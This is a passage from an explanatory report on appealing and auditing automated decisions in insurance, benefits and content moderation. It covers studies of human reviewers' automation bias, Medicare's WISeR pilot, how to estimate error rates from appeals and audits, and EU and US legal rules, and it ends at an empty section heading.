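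The reviewer needs the file as the software received it, the software's result, and the woman's reply. The order in which the reviewer reads them matters. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. Recording an answer first therefore makes a reviewer more independent, though not necessarily more accurate. The insurer could ask the reviewer to read the file and write down a provisional answer, then open the software's result and explain any difference.

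The woman must also be able to add evidence. A reviewer limited to the original file would never learn of a fact the software had missed.

The standard of review determines what the reviewer may do with that evidence. In Northern Ireland, a school appeal succeeds only if the school misapplied its admission criteria and the child would otherwise have got a place. An English panel can also uphold an appeal because the family's reasons outweigh the school's. For infant classes, English panels must apply a stricter test if another child would take the class over the legal limit of 30 pupils per teacher. In 2024/25, 9.7% of infant-class appeals succeeded, compared with 28.3% for other primary classes. The gap is large enough that the stricter test probably explains part of it, though the cases may differ in other ways.

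Discretion also makes results less predictable. Success rates for English secondary schools ranged from zero in some local authorities to 95.1% in Sunderland. The reviewer should still decide the whole request for the injection afresh, because checking only whether the software followed its instructions would miss the cases those instructions do not cover.

The reviewer's written decision should answer the woman's argument and name the evidence that settled it. The review also needs a deadline, with a consequence if the insurer misses it, such as treating the request as approved. If the insurer upholds the refusal, the woman should be able to appeal to someone outside the company, since the dispute may be about how the insurer interprets its own rules.

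### Medical necessity and the software's checklist

Suppose the woman's policy covers medically necessary treatment, and the software checks whether her notes record four weeks of physiotherapy and anti-inflammatory drugs. That is a reasonable proxy for most patients, since many improve without an injection. But she has kidney disease, which rules out the drugs, and a spinal condition that makes physiotherapy unsafe. A reviewer who correctly applies the same checklist will find no record of the four weeks and will uphold the refusal without considering whether the injection is necessary.

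Landau and colleagues warn against this substitution. A reviewer who applies the software's proxy only repeats its calculation by hand, so she repeats any mistake in it too.

Reviewers cannot always tell which items on a checklist are proxies. Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, has official coverage rules for many treatments. If a binding rule required four weeks of other treatment without exception, the reviewer could not waive it, and the woman would have to challenge the rule itself. An insurer could mark which of the software's checks come from the law or the policy and which the developer chose. Reviewers could then depart from the developer's checks whenever the legal criterion required it.

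### Colorado's definition as a checklist

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, passed in 2026, defines "meaningful human review" in enough detail to test a review against it. The tests below are suggestions, not part of the bill.

| Requirement | A possible test | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to approve, modify or override the decision | Give reviewers a planted wrong refusal and follow the case through to payment | A supervisor or the payment software blocks the reversal |
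| Consideration of relevant, available primary evidence | Put a decisive fact in the medical notes but leave it out of the software's summary | Reviewers miss the fact |
| Training for the review | Compare reviewers on cases with known errors before and after training | They find no more errors afterwards |
| No defaulting to the software's output | Have reviewers decide similar cases with and without the output | They miss many more errors when they can see it |
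| Enough information about the output's intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors | Ask reviewers what drove a refusal and which cases the software handles badly | They can only repeat the score |

The fourth requirement is the hardest to test, because a good reviewer should agree with the software whenever it is right. Suppose an insurer takes 200 old refusals, of which specialists consider 100 right and 100 wrong. Reviewers who can't see the software's result reverse 70 of the wrong refusals and 10 of the right ones. A comparable group who can see it reverse 45 of the wrong refusals and 5 of the right ones. Seeing the result prevented five mistaken reversals, but it also left 25 more patients with a wrong refusal. An agreement rate would show only that the second group upheld 150 of the 200 refusals.

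The definition doesn't include a deadline, written reasons or an outside appeal. The company chooses the reviewer, who may be the person who made the original decision. The right to a review also applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company could argue that reviews cost too much. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on the right by 1 January 2027, and these may fill some of the gaps.

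### Whether reviewers correct the software

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies expected of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight made it easier to adopt faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to submit that evidence for public approval, before they use an algorithm.

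Later experiments mostly support his doubts about people's abilities. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between job candidates, with or without advice from a simulated AI. With no advice or unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, they followed the advice up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the advice was poor.

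Training may not be enough to stop reviewers from accepting a system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors averaged 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. The study is small, but it suggests that an agency should measure what its training achieves rather than the hours spent on it.

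The effort needed to correct a decision also affects whether reviewers correct it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. An office that lets reviewers uphold a refusal with one click but requires a page of reasons to reverse it may likewise lead them to uphold more wrong refusals. The office should require the same amount of writing for both outcomes.

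People can do better when they have information that the software lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. A technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores, but staff could also draw on what the caller had told them. They were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task.

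Most of these studies tested people making decisions with advice from software, which is somewhat different from reviewing an appeal. An appeal reviewer has a complaint that may identify exactly what went wrong. That should make errors easier to find, but these experiments did not measure by how much.

### Fair-seeming appeals and accurate ones

In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation in a large online experiment. Whichever form they were given, participants rated the system no fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than participants with no appeal did, and they felt no more in control. In their written appeals, many objected to automation itself or to the platform's inconsistency, which a second review of one post could not resolve.

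Yurrita and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). They showed 267 people loan decisions and varied whether the decisions came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest them. The ability to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. Loan applicants may expect less from an appeal than people in a dispute with a social media platform. The studies also differed in design, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

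Neither experiment shows whether appeals correct mistakes. An insurer could phone every patient, listen politely and still uphold nearly all its wrong refusals. Its patients might rate it above a competitor that reverses most of its wrong refusals by form letter. Patient surveys can't show which insurer corrects more of its mistakes. One way to measure this is to plant known errors among the appealed cases and count how many the reviewers correct.

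Perceptions still matter in their own right. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people may reject even accurate decisions if they do not see the decision maker's authority as rightful. He recommends an impartial second look with published timelines, and remedies that can change the rule as well as the outcome. Such remedies would at least address the complaints about inconsistency that Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios found.

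### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a large test of AI-assisted review. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model operates in six states and covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including spinal injections and nerve stimulators. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that spending on one of them, skin substitutes, had risen nearly 700% in two years.

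Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), doctors can ask a private contractor for approval before treatment, or treat the patient first and have the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. The contractor's software helps check the request against Medicare's coverage rules. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Contractors can also dismiss a request for reasons such as an invalid patient number, without considering whether the treatment is necessary.

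A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a specialist. She should normally have an answer within three days, or two if the case is urgent. But the specialist reviews the case for the contractor that refused it. The doctor can use Medicare's ordinary appeals only after she provides the treatment and submits a claim, which Medicare will deny. If no clinic will risk going unpaid, the patient never gets an independent review.

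The contractors earn money from refusals. CMS pays them for each one according to this formula:

payment = typical cost of the treatment × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount accounts for claims that Medicare would have denied anyway. For a $1,000 treatment with a 10% discount, a contractor with a top quality score earns $1,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $225. A contractor with the lowest score earns a tenth less, or $202.50.

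CMS withholds or takes back the contractor's payment for a refusal if an appeal or a resubmission within 120 days reverses it. CMS pays only once per patient and service, so the contractor bears the cost of handling resubmissions. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents these rules as protection against wrong refusals, and says that CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a contractor.

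The rules do little about wrong refusals that nobody disputes, which earn a contractor as much as correct ones. A contractor with 1,000 such $225 payments in a quarter would lose $22,500 if its quality score fell from the highest to the lowest, but it could recover that money with 112 more undisputed refusals. The threat of removal may deter this, but the quality score alone would not. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* reports that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

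Much of what is known about the results comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS to get. The records show that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, refused more requests than it approved. The Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund puts the approval rate of one contractor in Washington state, where Virtix operates, at 47%. Innovaccer, the contractor in Ohio, told CMS before the launch that it would approve everything until its software was ready.

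In Texas, the contractor approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that failed at first (22 of every 38), so they did not default to the first result. But the figures don't show whether they were correcting the software or approving requests after doctors had sent missing documents.

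Delays are better documented. Sen. Cantwell's office reported in April that the University of Washington's medical system was waiting 15 to 20 days for approvals that used to take one to three. One contractor refused a steroid injection to Michael Edgerly, a veteran who could not walk because of back pain, and approval took four more weeks. CMS later required Virtix to submit a plan to correct its delays. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) notes that CMS's findings concerned lateness, not the accuracy of the software.

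Treatment also fell under the pilot. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other covered services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that services that did not need approval showed no significant change. The pilot therefore probably caused the fall. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

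EFF argues that clinicians protect patients only if they have enough time for each request and the authority to override the software. Checking whether they have both would require CMS to publish how long clinicians spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software. In a June letter, Rep. DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for more basic figures, including the rates of approval, dismissal and appeal.

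### Humans only on appeal

A design that needs less human work would let software make every first decision and involve people only when someone appeals. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose this in *How AI Can Learn from the Law*, mainly for medicine. They compare it with courts, where appeal judges see only a fraction of cases. Human experts would have more time for each dispute and could consider facts that are hard to put into numbers, while the software would keep most of its efficiency.

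The comparison with courts has a weakness, because a person has usually heard the case before it reaches the appeal judges. Under this proposal, no person considers the case until the appeal.

The larger problem is that many people never appeal. The invented benefits office refuses 10,000 applications a year, 1,500 of them wrongly. Suppose a review takes two hours and catches half of the wrong refusals it covers:

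| When a person reviews | Hours of review | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Before every refusal | 20,000 | 750 |
| Only on appeal, if one in ten people appeals | 2,000 | 75 |

Both designs correct the same number of errors per hour. Reviewing only appeals is more efficient if people with wrong refusals are more likely to appeal, or if their appeals help the reviewer find the mistake. Both conditions are plausible, but the evidence on who appeals is mixed. In a laboratory experiment on school places by Cerrone and colleagues, the 1,022 participants were more likely to file strong appeals than weak ones, but they also filed many that could not succeed. They did not file about three in ten of the appeals that were certain to win and would have made them better off. Real applicants also face barriers that laboratory participants do not, such as fear and short deadlines.

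Appeals also miss errors in a person's favour, since nobody appeals against a loan or treatment they wanted. Review only on appeal seems acceptable where a wrong decision does little harm and appealing is easy. For decisions like cutting off someone's home care, a person should review the case before the cut takes effect, as well as on appeal.

### Software as the reviewer

An AI system could review every refusal at little cost, including those that nobody appeals, and its reviews would not be affected by fatigue or a rude letter. The main risk is that it would make the same mistakes as the first system. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated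 even when different companies had built them. Buying the second model from another supplier is therefore not enough to make it an independent reviewer.

A second model is more useful if it receives information the first one lacked, such as the patient's reply or her full medical notes. An insurer could let it reverse a refusal that a patient has challenged, but require a person to make the decision if the model does not reverse it. WISeR has a similar rule for first decisions, under which software may approve a request but a clinician must confirm a refusal. The insurer would have to check a sample of the reversals, because some will be wrong and patients have no reason to report those.

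The reviewer who receives the remaining cases should not know that a second model did not reverse them, because she may treat that as another reason to refuse. Colorado's definition requires review by an "individual", so a company can't satisfy it with a second model alone, even a very accurate one.

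## What appeals reveal about the whole system

An insurer that reads several hundred of its reversed refusals together can learn which mistakes its system keeps making, as well as correcting each one. Landau and colleagues value contestability partly for this reason, and want agencies to monitor how many challenges people make and what they are about.

Managers often want to use the same records to find out how many decisions are wrong. Neither the appeal rate (the share of decisions that people challenge) nor the overturn rate (the share of those challenges that succeed) is the error rate.

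### Estimating the error rate

The invented benefits office refuses 10,000 applications in a year. People appeal 1,000 of the refusals, and reviewers overturn 600. Suppose for now that every reversal corrects an error and that every refusal the reviewers uphold was right. The office then knows about 600 wrong refusals and 400 right ones, but nothing about the other 9,000:

- If all 9,000 were right, the error rate is 600 ÷ 10,000 = 6%.
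- If all 9,000 were wrong, it is 9,600 ÷ 10,000 = 96%.

The overturn rate of 60% is not a fair estimate for the whole system because people don't appeal at random. Fear, short deadlines and lack of help stop some people with good cases from appealing, while many who know they earn too much see no point in it.

The overturn rate can also change even if the software makes the same 10,000 refusals. If the office shortened its deadline so that only 200 people managed to appeal, and 180 of them won, the rate would rise to 90%. If chatbots then helped 4,000 people appeal and 1,000 won, it would fall to 25%.

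To learn about the 9,000, the office has to look at some of them. It picks 400 at random, has experienced staff decide them afresh, and finds that 40 were wrong. That is 10%, which suggests about 900 wrong refusals among the 9,000. With the 600 from appeals, the total is about 1,500, or 15%. Another random sample would give a slightly different answer, so the office also calculates a 95% interval:

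- standard error: √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) = 0.015
- share of unappealed refusals that were wrong: 10% ± 1.96 × 1.5%, or 7.1% to 12.9%
- wrong refusals in total: 600 plus between 635 and 1,165, or about 12% to 18% of all refusals

At two hours a case, the audit takes 800 hours, compared with 2,000 for the appeals. Auditing only 100 cases would take 200 hours, but the same result of 10% would give a wider interval, from about 10% to 20%.

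The audit also shows that about 40% of the people who were wrongly refused appealed (600 of 1,500), compared with under 5% of those who were correctly refused (400 of 8,500). People with good cases were far more likely to appeal, but most of them did not.

### Mistaken reviewers and new evidence

Reviewers make mistakes in both directions. If 60 of the 600 reversals were mistaken and 100 of the 400 upheld refusals were wrong, the appealed cases contained 640 wrong refusals, only 40 more than the number reversed.

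Mistakes by the auditors matter more, because each case they check stands for more than 22 others. Suppose they recognise 75% of wrong refusals but also call 5% of right ones wrong. If p is the true share of wrong refusals among the 9,000, then:

0.10 = 0.75p + 0.05(1 − p), so p ≈ 7.1%

That is about 640 people instead of 900. If the auditors never marked a correct refusal as wrong but still missed a quarter of the incorrect ones, p would be 13.3%, or 1,200 people. The office can estimate its auditors' accuracy by mixing in cases whose correct outcome it already knows.

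Whether the office should count appeals won on new evidence depends on what it wants to know. Suppose 200 of the 600 successful applicants sent a payslip that the office had never seen. They were owed the money, but refusing them was reasonable given what was on file. The office should count all 600 if it wants to know how many people went without money they were entitled to, and only the other 400 if it wants to know how often its system misjudged the file. It should still find out why 200 people left out a payslip, since it may never have requested one on the application form.

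An audit that relied only on paper records would miss cases like these among the 9,000, because nobody who stayed silent sent in a payslip. The auditors would have to phone at least some of the people in their sample.

### Medicare Advantage

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide Medicare coverage and require advance approval for many treatments. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the American health policy research organisation KFF, gives the newest figures. In 2025, the six largest insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. Kaiser Permanente overturned 40% and Centene more than 90%.

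Insurers don't have to publish how many requests or appeals they received, so nobody can calculate even crude limits on the error rate for 2025. KFF points out that an insurer that reports approving 0% of appeals may have received none.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has the latest full counts. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of those, or about 9% of all denials (0.115 × 0.807). Nobody appealed 88.5% of the denials, so the method used for the benefits office puts the share of denials that were wrong between 9% and 98%.

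The drop from 81% to 67% does not show that insurers became stricter on appeal, because the 2025 figure covers only six insurers, leaves out urgent requests, and gives more weight to insurers with more members.

Figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay show how misleading overturn rates can be. They come from a government review of 19 insurers in June 2024, which KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises. The last two columns are calculated as before.

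| | Share of denials appealed | Overturn rate | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented benefits office | 10% | 60% | 6% | 96% |
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

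The overturn rate for nursing facilities is more than twice that for long-term care hospitals, but the lowest possible error rates differ by only four percentage points.

A 95% overturn rate is still alarming. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients necessary care, and raised concerns about the denials nobody appealed. naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of the nursing facility requests, and insurers overturned 97% of its appealed denials.

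KFF suggests another possible reason for the reversals. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a loss at that stage hurts the insurer's quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to reverse a denial that is appealed, whatever the merits of the case. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports that the inspectors could not tell whether the denials of rehabilitation and long-term hospital care were appropriate, and that they plan to examine a sample of case files.

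The inspectors had done this once before, for the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). They took a random sample of denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. They reviewed 247 of these, and specialists checked each denial against Medicare's coverage rules. If medical necessity was in question, a doctor read the records, and a panel of three doctors had to agree before the inspectors counted the treatment as necessary.

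By this test, 13.3% of the denials were wrong, with a 95% interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. Insurers reversed only about one in five of these wrong denials within three months, or 2.8% of all the denials.

The 2.8% is also well below the share of denials that insurers reversed on appeal that year. According to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials. The inspectors' estimate is imprecise (1.4% to 5.7%) and covers fewer insurers, but the gap suggests that many reversals did not correct the kind of error the inspectors were looking for.

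The 13.3% may no longer hold. One common cause of the wrong denials was insurers applying their own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI scan. A federal rule has restricted this for coverage from 2024. Nobody has published a comparable audit of more recent denials, so the best estimate of the error rate is seven years old.

### Content moderation in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge an online platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or make content less visible. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in two years and the platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30%).

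Platforms make far more decisions than users appeal. InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026) says that platforms reported more than nine billion decisions in the first half of 2025. At that pace they would make 36 billion in two years, of which users appealed under 0.5% and platforms reversed about 0.14%. The overall error rate could be almost anything between 0.14% and 99.7%, because appeals don't show how many of the unappealed decisions were wrong. A platform could advertise the 0.14%, or a critic could quote the 30% of appeals that succeeded, without either figure measuring that rate.

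In a later tally, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard finds that very large platforms fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. Google Search alone logged 17.8 million complaints, so a change at one service can shift the overall rate.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the platform. According to InfoCom, these bodies handled more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they completed. But these bodies may not be reliable judges of error. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that the platform pays the costs whoever wins. They argue that the fees now reward quantity over quality, and call for empirical research.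 One useful study would have a second body decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the first result.

Appeals show what kinds of mistakes a system makes better than they show how many. Hughes (2026) says in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the decisions of Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body he runs, reveal recurring problems in moderation when read together. He has an interest in saying so, but the point is sound.

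### From one reversal to a repair

Suppose a reviewer at the benefits office reverses a refusal because the software treated a one-off back payment as monthly income. The office could then work through these steps:

1. **Code the cause.** The reviewer records why she reversed the decision, using a short list that includes the five sources of error and new evidence. She can choose more than one. By the end of the year, 40 of the 600 reversals involve back payments.
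2. **Search for others.** Staff correct the rule in a test copy of the software and rerun all 10,000 refusals. The result changes to an approval for 300 people, including the 40 who won their appeals. Staff also rerun earlier years in which the rule was in use.
3. **Correct their cases.** The office pays the other 260 what it owes them without waiting for an appeal, even if the deadline has passed.
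4. **Fix the live system.** Until the correction is ready, staff decide applications with back payments by hand.
5. **Retest.** Staff run saved cases and planted errors through the new version, and check whether it wrongly refuses anyone the old version approved.
6. **Publish.** The office announces what went wrong, how many people it affected, how many have been paid and when the fix took effect.

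In one case from the 2022 audit of Medicare Advantage, an insurer refused to pay a $108 claim because its software had picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, making the provider appear to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer noticed the error only when the HHS Office of Inspector General asked for the file. It then searched for other affected claims and reported that there might be 163.

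An institution may stop before the third step, as Australia's Department of Human Services did when it corrected only the Robodebt cases it had lost.

The search is harder when the fault is in a model's training data. A retrained model may change hundreds of results for reasons unrelated to the fault, so the office should use it to choose cases for a person to recheck, not to reverse refusals automatically.

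Abiri recommends publishing dated change logs that explain what changed and why, along with regular reports on how the rules performed. He warns that revealing faults without a path to improvement can reduce trust, which is a reason to announce each fault together with its repair. The office should also publish the numbers of decisions, appeals and reversals, not only percentages. Medicare Advantage is moving slowly in this direction. In 2026 the government began a pilot that collects figures by plan and type of service, and expects to require them from all plans in 2027.

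### Retraining a model on appeals

It is tempting to feed successful appeals back into the model as corrected examples and treat every other refusal as right. Suppose half of the 10,000 refused applicants live near a free advice centre and half do not, and that the software makes equally many mistakes about both groups:

| | Near an advice centre | Far from one |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 5,000 | 5,000 |
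| Wrong refusals | 750 | 750 |
| Overturned on appeal | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong refusals still labelled as right | 250 | 650 |
| Apparent error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Real error rate | 15% | 15% |

A model trained on these labels would learn to approve more people like those in the first group and to keep refusing people like those in the second. It could do this from postcodes, without data on where the advice centres are. The second group would still file few appeals, so the next round of training would repeat the mistake.

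Appeal rates can differ widely. In 2024, people appealed 1.6% of Kaiser's Medicare Advantage denials and 19.9% of CVS Health's, according to KFF. If a model were trained on appeals from both, its training data would contain about 12 times as many examples per denial from CVS as from Kaiser.

The office can avoid much of this by also training the model on its audited cases. It should give each audited refusal a weight of 22.5, because 400 cases represent 9,000, and each appealed case a weight of 1. It should leave out unappealed refusals that nobody has checked. It also needs a random sample of approvals, which appeals never cover. Forty wrong refusals from one audit are too few to train a model well, so the office may have to combine several years of audits or add the cases it decides by hand to keep its off-ramp usable.

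### When to pause or withdraw a system

Landau and colleagues say that a high rate of challenges may suggest flaws serious enough to require redesigning a system or taking it out of use. But a low rate is no reassurance, since few of the people MiDAS wrongly accused of fraud appealed. An office should therefore base its triggers on audits as well as appeals, and set them before launch, when nobody yet has results to defend. These are illustrative:

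| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | The whole 95% interval for wrong refusals is above 10% | Pause automated refusals |
| Single cause | One fault affects over 100 people and staff can't fix it within two weeks | Decide those cases by hand |
| Appeals | The monthly number doubles, or one cause accounts for a quarter of reversals | Investigate within a week |
| Records | Staff can't reproduce one in 20 sampled decisions | Pause automated refusals |
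| Failed repair | The audit trigger is met again after a fix and a retest | Retire the system |

With its audit of 400 cases, the benefits office would have to pause the system, because the interval starts at about 12%, above the 10% limit. If it audited only 100 cases, the interval would start just under 10%, and the same faulty system would keep running because the audit was small. The office could use the middle estimate instead, but it would then sometimes pause a system that was within the limit.

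The 10% limit is arbitrary. A better limit would depend on how many mistakes staff make without the software, which the office can measure from the cases it decides by hand. If staff wrongly refuse as many people as the software does, switching it off gains little.

Michigan's MiDAS system made fraud findings by itself for 22 months before staff warnings led the state to stop the automated findings. In a later review, the state reversed 85% of them. If the early findings were wrong as often, checking 20 at random in the first month would have taken a few days and revealed about 17 errors.

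Michigan's alternative was to have investigators make the findings, but the same review reversed 44% of the findings that had involved an investigator. An office that stops using its automated system should keep auditing the decisions its staff make by hand.

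## Which stages the law covers

Whether an office has to audit its decisions, or even say that software made them, depends on where it is and who runs it. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, noticed that American proposals mostly tried to govern whole systems in advance. They argued for adding an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process. They also described four types of contestation law, which differ in two ways. A law can set precise rules or a broad standard, and it can concentrate on procedure or also give the person a right to a particular result. These examples roughly fit the four types:

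| | Mainly procedure | Also a right to a result |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rules | US copyright takedowns: a platform restores a post after a counter-notice unless the complainant sues | US credit card disputes: the law lists the billing errors a lender must correct and sets deadlines |
| Broad standard | The EU right to contest an automated decision | The EU right to have search engines remove outdated or irrelevant links |

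Precise rules would be easier for the refused loan applicant to use because she would know what to send and when to expect an answer, but they would not guarantee a correct decision. A broad standard can adapt to loans, jobs and benefits, though she may need a court to tell her what it requires.

### The stages compared

A dash means that the instrument has no specific duty at that stage. M-25-21 is a White House memorandum to US federal agencies.

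| Stage | EU: GDPR | EU: AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | Colorado: SB 26-189, from January 2027 | US agencies: M-25-21 | Canadian agencies: directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Limited grounds for fully automated decisions; impact assessment | Impact assessment by public bodies and some companies | – | Impact assessment | Published impact assessment |
| Design | General duty to build in data protection | Risk management, data quality, accuracy | Developers describe uses, training data and limits | Testing before use | Bias testing; peer review of riskier systems |
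| Notice | When collecting data | Operators tell people they use the system | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Public inventory, no specific duty to notify individuals | Before the decision |
| Evidence | Access to the data and the logic involved | Explanation of the system's role | Data and its sources, software version, correction | – | Explanation of the decision |
| Records | General duty to show compliance | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | Three years | Documented assessments | Records of decisions |
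| Review | Human intervention and a right to contest | Trained overseers, but no appeal | Where commercially reasonable | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | Ways to challenge; a person decides in riskier cases |
| Monitoring | Reassessment when risks change | Monitoring by developers and operators | – | Ongoing monitoring | Regular checks on results |

Colorado's law imposes no duty at two stages where an office could find errors that nobody appeals. Canada's directive imposes a specific duty at every stage, but it binds only federal departments.

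### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute, that statute must contain suitable safeguards, so the protection for someone refused a benefit may depend on what her country's legislature wrote.

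The word "solely" seems to exclude decisions by a loan officer who formally refuses everyone with a score below 580. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar case, in which a bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighted the applicant's information, and argued that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank would not have known how the score was calculated.

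The ruling probably covers the officer bound by the 580 rule. It is less clear whether the ruling covers an officer who is allowed to lend at 575 but rarely does, because the Court didn't define how strong the bank's reliance must be.

Colorado's Act draws the line elsewhere. It applies if the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an output may count under the state's adopted rules if the person deciding merely reviews it. The firm's example is a hiring manager who mostly interviews the candidates an AI tool ranked highest. Colorado's Act would also cover the officer with discretion.

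California's privacy regulations for automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's Act. They cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that many automated systems may fall outside the regulations because the underlying privacy law is limited in scope.

### Explanations and trade secrets in the EU

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that the customer might not pay. The Court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A formula alone would not be enough, nor would a long description of every step if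 the customer could not follow it. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

That last suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, which may not include the stranger's debt. But the GDPR also entitles people to get a copy of their data and have errors corrected, and those rights are probably more useful to the loan applicant than the explanation.

An operator that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Austrian law could not exclude access in every case where disclosure would endanger a trade secret. Having an authority or court review the claim is a good compromise for contestability because someone other than the company decides what stays secret, though the applicant may have to wait for a ruling before she can argue her case. Colorado's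 Act lets the company decide to withhold a trade secret, as long as it tells the person.

### What the AI omnibus changed

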